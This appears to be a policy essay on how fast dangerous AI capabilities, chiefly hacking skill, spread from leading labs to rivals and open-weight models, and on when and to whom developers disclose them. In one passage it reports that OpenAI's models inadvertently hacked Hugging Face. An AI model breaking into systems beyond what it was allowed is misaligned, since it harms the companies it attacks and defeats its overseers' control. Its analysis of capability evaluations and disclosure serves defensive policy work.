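OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success, and published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time spent reasoning. It withheld the algorithm and the training problems. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

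The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, with results close to o1-preview's in competition mathematics. On 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with open weights and a paper on the method. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, against 79.2 for the finished version of o1, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks before. The lag from o1-preview to an open-weight match was just over four months.

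R1 was also cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a catalogue of work by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the base model's final training run. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or buying the chips.

It is hard to judge how much the o1 announcement helped DeepSeek. Outsiders who wanted to build a reasoning model in 2024 had several methods to choose from, such as searching through a tree of possible steps or training a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek tried both without success, according to its R1 paper. OpenAI had said publicly that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning worked, which could have helped rivals narrow their options. But DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm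 it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could try o1. It was already working in this direction, and o1 probably gave it a reason to commit more computing power.

### Measurements of the lag in 2026

Several groups now measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, roughly by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and the release of closed models with similar scores. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the lag had averaged four months since January. It noted in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly from the previous October, when it was about three months.

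The most detailed figures on hacking skill come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in the result for long attacks because it has few such tests.

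Evaluators disagree about whether hacking skill spreads faster or more slowly than general ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it six months behind overall but only four months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch found the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, put the best open-weight model of the time six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with Epoch's general estimate of four months. These results suggest that changing the tests or models can shift the estimated lag by two or three months, so a developer shouldn't plan around any single estimate.

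Models that later match a capability also tend to be cheaper to run. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with V4-Pro, a DeepSeek model that did less well on such attacks.

### Who caught up with Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the first rough match came at most about three weeks later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, compared the two models. On the six longest of AISI's short tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, Mythos Preview succeeded every time within a tight limit on how much text it could generate. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and solved the sixth when AISI lifted the limit.

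A newer version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on longer attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated break-in to a corporate network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert 20 hours. The newer Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos Preview was also the only model to finish AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower. OpenAI had come close to the capability that Anthropic showed in April, but Anthropic had improved its model in the meantime.

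By late July, four closed models on public release and one open-weight model had completed "The Last Ones". UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, and it succeeded once in ten attempts. In a separate test based on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the strongest closed models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

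Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August and matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on one security test but not on another. According to Z.ai's own page for *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Fable 5 at 83.8. On ExploitBench, where the model must turn a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4 against Fable 5's 78.0. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4 on ExploitBench two months earlier. Z.ai used the same base model for both versions, so the whole gain came from further training, which included practice at hacking in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai thought the model dangerous enough to delay releasing the weights by two weeks and give selected security partners access first.

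A much fuller open-weight match came in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two performed about equally, and neither completed the hardest network. AISI did not have to modify Kimi or trick it into helping. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost at about $42 per successful attack.

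The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5 in about five months. Since Mythos 5 represented the frontier of closed models in June, Kimi K3.1 Pro has very probably caught up with Mythos Preview too, about seven months after Anthropic announced it. A direct comparison on the older tests could move that date a little.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. Any customer can collect these answers, so selling access gives competitors a way to replicate the stronger model's capability even if the developer keeps the weights and the method secret.

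DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by its own R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 per cent. Written reasoning is unusually good training material, which helps explain why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning.

Distillation can make a copy seem closer to the original than it is. In March 2023 a Stanford team trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and rated the two about equal in its own blind comparison. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested such imitations more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) and found that the copies had picked up the original's confident style but little of its accuracy, except on tasks that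 the copied examples covered well. A rival that mainly wants to copy hacking skill could exploit that exception by asking only about hacking, provided that the stronger model answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Next Web reported that in September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

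Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere do use it, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters also quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic's figures suggest that its contribution varies by company. The 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number DeepSeek used to train its small models from R1, whereas the 13 million it attributed to MiniMax would be a substantial training set.

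Restricting access to vetted users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes distillation much harder, but this protects less once a competitor sells a similar model. From 23 April, anyone could try to distill GPT-5.5, which had nearly the same hacking skill, though its safeguards might refuse some requests. There is no public evidence that Moonshot or Z.ai did so, and they had other ways to improve, such as the training on practice tasks used for GLM-5.3.

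### Would the matches have come anyway?

These are the main cases side by side. The lags run from the first public showing.

| Capability | First shown | First match by another developer | First open-weight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019 | By August 2019 (6 months) | August 2019 (6 months) |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | December 2020 (7 months) | May 2022 (23 months) |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | March 2023 (3½ months) | December 2023 (12 months) |
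| o1-preview | September 2024 | November 2024 (10 weeks) | January 2025 (4 months) |
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | April 2026 | April 2026, roughly (3 weeks at most) | November 2026 (about 7 months) |

Some of the entries in the table are imitations. Meta set out to copy GPT-3, and the Brown graduates set out to copy GPT-2. But GPT-5.5 can't be a response to Mythos Preview, because a company needs months to train and test such a model and OpenAI had three weeks. OpenAI must have been well on the way to the same capability before Anthropic announced anything.

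Leading developers have much in common that would produce such coincidences. They build on the same published designs, and most of them train on Nvidia chips. People also carry methods from one company to another. Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, helped found Anthropic in 2021, so its founders did not need a demonstration from OpenAI to know how to train a large language model.

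Rivals can also match a capability months after it is shown without copying anything, because they are improving steadily themselves. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks a leading model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A rival that improves at the same rate but started six months later will reach each level of skill six months after the leader, whether or not the leader discloses its results. Showing that disclosure had an effect would require evidence that the rival sped up after a demonstration and the lag shrank.

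The gap in hacking skill between leading and open-weight models did not clearly narrow after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI judged in December that the gap had broadly held since July. This is weak evidence against a large effect of disclosure on rivals' progress, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had jumped well ahead of the earlier trend, and open-weight developers had to improve faster than before just to stay the same distance behind. Anthropic's news may have spurred them to do so, or they may have been following the same research a few months late.

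A proper test would also need a list of capabilities that developers found but kept quiet about, with the dates on which rivals matched them. Companies seldom publish such dates. Two entries on that list would be the Claude of 2022 and Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In both cases a rival matched the result without being shown it, but the public is much less likely to learn of a capability that only one company ever reached.

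## When does a delay help defenders more than attackers?

The months before others match a dangerous capability protect people only if defenders learn of it and use the time to prepare. But attackers may learn of it too, so a developer has to judge which side will gain more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide this for published research. The paper was a response to the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides took arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown graduates who replicated the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, and he criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer.

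### What each side gains from publication

Attackers gain little from a publication if they can't use it, or if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or got it from other attackers. Attackers between these two groups gain most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the developer reveals. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it, working code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who couldn't afford the training.

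Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the defence, which researchers often give, that another group is about to publish the same thing. If every group relied on that defence, nobody would hold anything back. Their advice is harder to follow for a developer whose rivals have not promised to hold back, since its restraint may gain only a few weeks, as in the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

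Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new that they can act on, and if a fix exists and reaches everyone who needs it. The owner of a website can repair a flaw for all its users at once, but locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and he knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys. In other fields the knowledge itself favours attack. For example, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone protect themselves from one.

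Shevlane and Dafoe expected many misuses of AI to be harder to fix than software flaws, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that can't be patched. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. Grover's developers found that when a detector filtered the model's fake news articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

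Their conclusion covers only security, not what openness contributes to science, the economy and public oversight of laboratories, so a publication that fails their test could still be worthwhile. The conclusion also fits fake voices better than hacking, the capability at the centre of the 2026 disputes, because hackers mostly attack software, which people can usually patch.

### Why the largest developers usually know first

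A developer can give defenders a head start only if it finds the capability before attackers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the companies that spend most on computing usually find new capabilities first. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls. Training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models, which keeps them ahead.

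Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The company with the largest budget reaches that level first, mid-sized companies follow once the cost falls enough, and eventually individuals can afford it too. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the capability's discovery and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". By the end of this period, the leading company should have a stronger model, which defenders could use to find software flaws before attackers with weaker models do.

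A developer can lose this head start by testing poorly, publishing the weights or letting somebody steal them. Some dangerous capabilities may also need little computing power. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power that GPT-3 did, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous specialised biological tool.

### A worked example

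In an invented example, a developer discovers a dangerous capability today. Defenders need nine months to protect themselves once they start. Attackers need six months to acquire the capability if the developer publishes everything, or twelve if it says nothing. If attackers are ready at month $a$ and defenders at month $d$, people are exposed for $\max(0, d - a)$ months.

After full publication, attackers are ready at month 6 and defenders at month 9, which leaves three months of exposure. If the developer says nothing, attackers need until month 12. But if defenders learn of the danger only from the first attacks, they need until month 21, so the exposure starts six months later and lasts nine months instead of three.

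The developer could instead tell some defenders privately and publish everything three months later. Those defenders would be ready at month 9, at the same time as the attackers. Everyone else would start at month 3 and finish at month 12, three months after the attackers. If the developer issued a public warning that left out the method, all defenders could start today and finish at month 9. Nobody would be exposed unless the news alone helped attackers finish in under nine months.

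| What the developer does | Defenders start | Defenders ready | Attackers ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything now | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Says nothing | Month 12 | Month 21 | Month 12 | 9 months |
| Publishes after three months' private notice: defenders it told | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |
| Publishes after three months' private notice: everyone else | Month 3 | Month 12 | Month 9 | 3 months |
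| Warns the public but withholds the method | Month 0 | Month 9 | Month 6 to 12 | None if attackers need at least 9 months |

Extending the private notice can harm outsiders, the people who are not told. If the developer publishes after six months, attackers are ready at month 12 and outsiders at month 15, so the exposure starts later but still lasts three months. If it publishes after nine months, attackers are still ready at month 12, without needing the publication, but outsiders are not ready until month 18, so their exposure doubles to six months.

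The public warning does so well here because the example assumes that defenders don't need the method. If they need 14 months without it, and attackers who have heard the warning need ten, the exposure lasts four months, which is longer than after full publication. A developer could avoid some of this exposure by warning everyone and privately giving the method to the few organisations that make the fixes.

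### Software flaws

Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, so early warning should help most in software. But attackers move in days, and the organisations that have to install the patches take months.

*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers newly began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026. The average time from public disclosure to exploitation was three days. Attackers often act before disclosure. Google's security business Mandiant estimated from its 2025 data that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The figure is negative because attackers routinely use flaws before a patch exists. In 2018 the average was 63 days (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant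 finds*).

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit published flaws vary widely with the set of flaws counted. In *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, Heaton (2026) examined 1,656 flaws from the American government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days. About 13 per cent of the flaws were in use by the day of publication, while 47 per cent took more than a year. The catalogue opened only in 2021, so it records some older flaws long after attackers first used them. Even so, Heaton's count suggests that a flaw stays useful to attackers for years if people don't install the patch.

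Many organisations are slow to patch flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are already using and 107 days for others. Those figures from Moody's, the credit rating company, use data from February 2026, and both attack and repair may have sped up since. Verizon's annual study of more than 13,000 organisations found a median of 43 days for a complete repair, up from 32 the year before. CyberScoop reported that the same organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the government's catalogue, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. AI probably did not cause that decline, because Verizon's data predates the surge in AI-assisted research, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out.

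The timing model puts a typical organisation's exposure at 84 days after a flaw becomes public, using Rapid7's figure of three days for attackers and Moody's figure of 87 for defenders. Using Verizon's median would reduce that to 40 days. Both results are rough because the companies studied different flaws and organisations. Notifying the vendor privately can ensure that a patch exists on the day of publication, but it can't help the hospitals and water companies that still have to install it, and nobody can tell all of them without also telling attackers.

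Defenders have more time if a developer discloses a model's general ability to find flaws, because attackers still need a model that can do the same. AISI treats the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones as preparation time for defenders. That is longer than either of Moody's medians, so many organisations could clear most of their known flaws before open-weight models catch up. But a median doesn't show how long the slower half takes, and one neglected machine may be enough to let an attacker in.

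Using AI for defence also gives defenders more flaws to repair. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing how quickly flaws are discovered and exploited. Greig (2026), in a news article on the study in *Google*, reports that researchers and vendors disclosed 5,045 flaws in January and 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited 141 different flaws by August, compared with 127 in the whole previous year. Google's analysts attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to faster attacks on high-risk flaws and thought attackers might be using AI to work backwards from patches. A programme that gives defenders early access to a powerful model, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, therefore also needs people who can install the repairs.

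On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter describing a "limited window" to strengthen defences before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread in the coming months (OpenAI, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*). The letter asks every organisation to treat this work as an incident that takes priority over everything except critical operations. It also asks governments to pay for defence at essential services that lack staff and money, and AI companies to provide models, funding and training. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) summarised the letter as a warning that organisations had only months to prepare.

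The letter warns the public without describing a method of attack, so attackers can have learned very little from it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports that in July OpenAI's own models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone following the news in August knew that AI could break into real companies. But the letter gives no evidence for how long the window will last, and it recommends AI tools that its best-known signatories sell.

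If the signatories are right about the window, delay in this domain has an end point. Google's Francis deSouza made a similar argument in April in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026). He expects developers eventually to use AI to check code as they write it, which should make software harder to attack than ever. The danger is greatest during the transition, while old software remains in use and attackers have the new tools.

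### Cryptographic standards

Replacing a cryptographic standard takes years, because the same algorithm is built into browsers, bank cards and industrial machines that owners rarely update. In February 2005, Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced an attack on SHA-1, an algorithm that once helped browsers check a website's identity. The attack was faster than SHA-1's designers had meant to allow, but it still required too much computation to carry out. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public websites in January 2017. A month later, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI carried out the first public attack. The American standards agency NIST wants the last uses of SHA-1 to end by 2030.

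Publishing the weakness worked in that case because defenders had 12 years before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack, and browser makers needed nearly all of that time. They had that long only because the attack was expensive. Suppose a model finds a cheap attack, replacement takes eight years, and attackers need as long as they did in the invented example. Full publication leaves systems exposed for 90 months, and a warning that lets attackers finish in ten months leaves them exposed for 86. Neither is acceptable, so protecting defenders depends almost entirely on keeping the method from attackers for years.

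Shevlane and Dafoe describe an "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could make a discovery. Withholding it could protect people for a long time. But if an AI model made the discovery, anyone with a similar model may be able to make it too, so the delay may last only until others have such a model.

Encrypted data adds a further difficulty, because attackers can record messages today and read them once they have a method. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality, with quantum computers in mind. Let $x$ be the number of years for which data must stay secret, $y$ the years needed to replace the old standard and $z$ the years until attackers can break it. Some data will be exposed if

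$$x + y > z.$$

If medical records must stay secret for ten years and replacing their encryption takes eight, the records are safe only if attackers are at least 18 years from being able to break the old encryption. This is why governments began moving to post-quantum standards before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old ones. It is also a strong reason to warn people early, since each month that the old standards stay in use lets attackers store more messages to decrypt later.

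### Biological threats

Some biological threats may have no fix. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, more than 40 years after they identified the virus. If defenders can never be ready, the exposure begins when attackers are ready and has no end. In the invented example, people would then have 12 safe months under silence and only six under full publication. A delay can't shorten the exposure, but six more months without an attack are worth having. Publishing the method would be very hard to justify on security grounds.

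Defenders need details when a vaccine or treatment is possible. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, vaccine designers started work within days, and Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December. A general warning that some new virus was dangerous would not have let them start. Similarly, a warning that an AI model can design harmful viruses would give vaccine makers no virus to work on, but it might draw the attention of people who want to cause harm.

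A warning can still prompt other defences. Pilz and colleagues mention controls on laboratory equipment and screening by companies that make DNA to order, which make it harder to turn a dangerous design into a real organism. The developer could privately warn the governments and suppliers responsible. Private notice has a better chance of reaching the right people here than in software, where millions of organisations have to install a patch. A stronger AI model may not help much with treatment, since Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein predictor could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

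### What nobody has measured

The case for a public warning depends on how much faster attackers move once they know a capability exists, and no one has measured this for any dangerous capability. In the invented example, a warning is safe if it saves attackers no more than three of their 12 months. But a state that had believed a particular cipher to be unbreakable might save years if it learned the cipher could be broken.

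Attackers' own progress is also hard to observe. The best open-weight model shows what they could use, but they may take months to adopt it. Of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, only 8 per cent described AI playing an operational part. Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the security company VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited just 1 per cent of the flaws AI had discovered. If attackers in the example needed 12 months after full publication, defenders would finish three months before them and openness would do no harm. If attackers secretly had the capability already, withholding it would protect nobody, and publishing at once would leave defenders exposed for the shortest time.

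Defenders may also ignore a warning. Suppose attackers are ready at month 10, and some defenders don't start until the first attacks, which leaves them exposed for nine months. If more than a third of defenders wait this long, average exposure exceeds the three months that follow full publication, assuming publication persuades everyone to act. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only a quarter of the flaws in the government's catalogue, so widespread delay is a serious possibility. This is an argument for revealing more, because a convincing demonstration may persuade people who would ignore a general warning.

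The number of attackers can reverse the result again. Full publication may give the capability to everyone in the Goldilocks zone, while silence may limit it to one or two groups that could develop it themselves. Ten groups attacking during three months of exposure add up to 30 group-months of attacks, while two groups attacking over nine months add up to 18. Silence would then do less damage despite the longer exposure, unless those two groups are much more skilled than the other eight or choose more important targets.

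## What should a developer do before it shows a capability?

Defenders can use a head start only if somebody tells them they have one. Researchers and an industry body have proposed procedures for giving that warning. The leading companies also have their own safety frameworks, but these cover when to release a model in much more detail than when to announce what it can do.

### A clearing house for warnings

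The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy based its 2024 clearing-house proposal on interviews with 66 experts in government, industry, universities and civil society. The proposal divides the work among finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders discover a dangerous capability and report it to the coordinator. They are usually the developer's own testers, but they can also be contractors, independent researchers or a government institute. The coordinator, ideally an office in the American government, sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to defenders chosen according to the danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would lead on hacking and the health department on biological weapons. The coordinator itself would handle capabilities that fit no existing agency, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. The institute expected between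 100 and 1,000 reports a year, which it thought 15 staff could handle for about $8 million.

A report to defenders would identify the model and describe the tests, the results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because these are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing model.

The institute illustrates the process with an invented case. Partway through training, a leading company finds that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA's staff check the result, find it alarming and inform the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model's weights. Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find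 flaws in several infrastructure sectors so that the owners can patch them. Policymakers also impose security requirements on American developers. Over the next year, attacks on infrastructure succeed much less often. When a hostile state later develops a similar model, it achieves almost nothing with it.

The good outcome in this story depends on having that year. The first rough match for Claude Mythos Preview came within three weeks, and the first open-weight match after about seven months. Seven months might be enough to find the flaws, write the patches and install most of them, but three weeks would not be, although the first company to catch up is unlikely to attack a power station. The story also assumes that agencies and infrastructure owners can spend months on urgent repairs without anyone outside guessing why.

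Nobody in the story ever tells the public. The institute wants defenders to have as much time as possible before the news gets out, but it does not propose a date for making it public. It wants a deadline for telling the government, and cites an American law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident.

The proposal partly supplies the outsider that AI disclosure lacks. In a second hypothetical case, academics testing a biological design tool before its release discover that it could help someone make a dangerous virus and get the DNA order past suppliers' screening. If the developer does not report this, the academics can report it to the coordinator themselves, with legal protection against retaliation. This works only if the developer has let outsiders test the model or an employee is willing to come forward.

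### Should competitors hear too?

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling more people. Governments would receive the most information, including the design and training methods of models still in training, which the clearing-house proposal deliberately excludes. Other developers and independent experts in universities and civil society would also receive evidence of dangerous capabilities, records of accidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. For cybersecurity, evidence of dangerous capabilities would include signs that a model can write malicious software or break cryptographic systems.

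Competitors that hear of a capability can test their own models for it and strengthen their safeguards. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports only with developers that contribute their own, to give companies a reason to join. A developer could remove its name from the version that competitors see, though they might recognise the developer from the tests it ran.

Telling other leading developers is risky because they are the best able to replicate the capability. This risk matters little for hacking skill, which they already test for. A rival that has a capability without realising it also badly needs the warning. If nobody else has thought to test for the capability, the developer has a better case for telling only the government at first.

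A duty to report can also discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a capability has nothing to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report and penalising false reports. In a voluntary scheme, each company could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as it participates in good faith. They leave the timing open. Reports might be due a set number of days before or after a model's release, or when the model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. The choice matters because a deadline based on release would not apply to a model that the company keeps for its own use.

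### What to publish about biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sets out which parts of a biological safety test to share with each of three audiences.

| Audience | What they would learn | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The question, the general method, who took part, the main findings and the study's limits | Outsiders can judge whether the result is credible, and attackers gain little |
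| Trusted agencies, researchers and developers | Detailed scenarios for misuse, full methods, detailed results and ways of getting more out of the model | Experts can improve the tests, but the details might guide an attacker |
| The developer, the evaluator and sometimes the government | Specific weaknesses in the model, training data and private test sets | Someone could exploit these directly |

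For a test made up of set questions, the public report would include one sample question, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed. Many of the experts wanted to publish techniques for getting better performance from a model, but too few agreed for these to go in the public tier.

A specific weakness, such as a reliable way to make a particular model give hazardous answers, would stay private until the developer had fixed it or a set time had passed. The Frontier Model Forum gives 12 months as an example. This is the only limit on secrecy in the three proposals, and it covers flaws in a model's safeguards, so a capability the developer cannot remove could stay private indefinitely.

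The tiers also depend on the test result. Some experts favour more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model has one, the developer might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but readers can compare reports. If a developer names the branch of biology in five reports and omits it from the sixth, readers may guess why, much as Georgy Flyorov did when American physicists stopped publishing on fission. A developer could avoid most such clues by deciding before the test what the public report will contain.

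### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has the clearest deadline for telling the public about an unreleased model. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis "within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The 30-day rule covers only two risks: sabotage by a model that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Hacking skill by itself does not start the 30 days, even though it was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic also decides for itself when it has "determined" that the rule applies.

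The published analysis can leave some information out. Anthropic may remove "information that could be exploited to cause harm" from its regular reports, along with trade secrets and anything the law forbids it to publish. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve the report, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, can demand an outside review. If the review is public, the reviewers can object to a redaction, but they cannot reveal the redacted information.

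OpenAI's written commitments concern models that it releases. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its test results "for major deployments", with redactions "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union, promises details "when a model launches". Neither document sets a date for announcing a dangerous capability in a model that OpenAI does not release.

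Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform government authorities if it judges that a model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. This commitment does not include telling the public.

OpenAI went further than its written commitments in August 2026. On 6 August, it concluded from tests of Astra, an unreleased model, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. The company announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it wanted to be open with the public and with people who work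 on safety and security.

The announcement included no method or scores. OpenAI described stricter security around Astra, monitoring of everything the model did as an agent, and a pause on internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. The public therefore heard about the capability before those tests had confirmed it. Under the clearing-house proposal, government experts would have checked the result first.

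Whether this broke the norm of staged disclosure depends on what "taken responsibility" means. OpenAI had begun to add safeguards but had not finished testing. Rivals probably learned little from the announcement, because Mythos Preview had already shown in April that a model could be very good at hacking. The announcement warned defenders without giving attackers a method, an approach that did well in the timing example. Potential customers also learned from it that OpenAI's next model would be unusually powerful.

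The announcement also exposed a gap in OpenAI's preparations. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model became Critical, and it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it had not established that Astra was Critical, and it paused only some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave more detail on monitoring and security. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing needs. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that by 1 September OpenAI was preparing a broad release in which only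 a limited group of testers would get Astra's full hacking ability.

### The choices in designing a procedure

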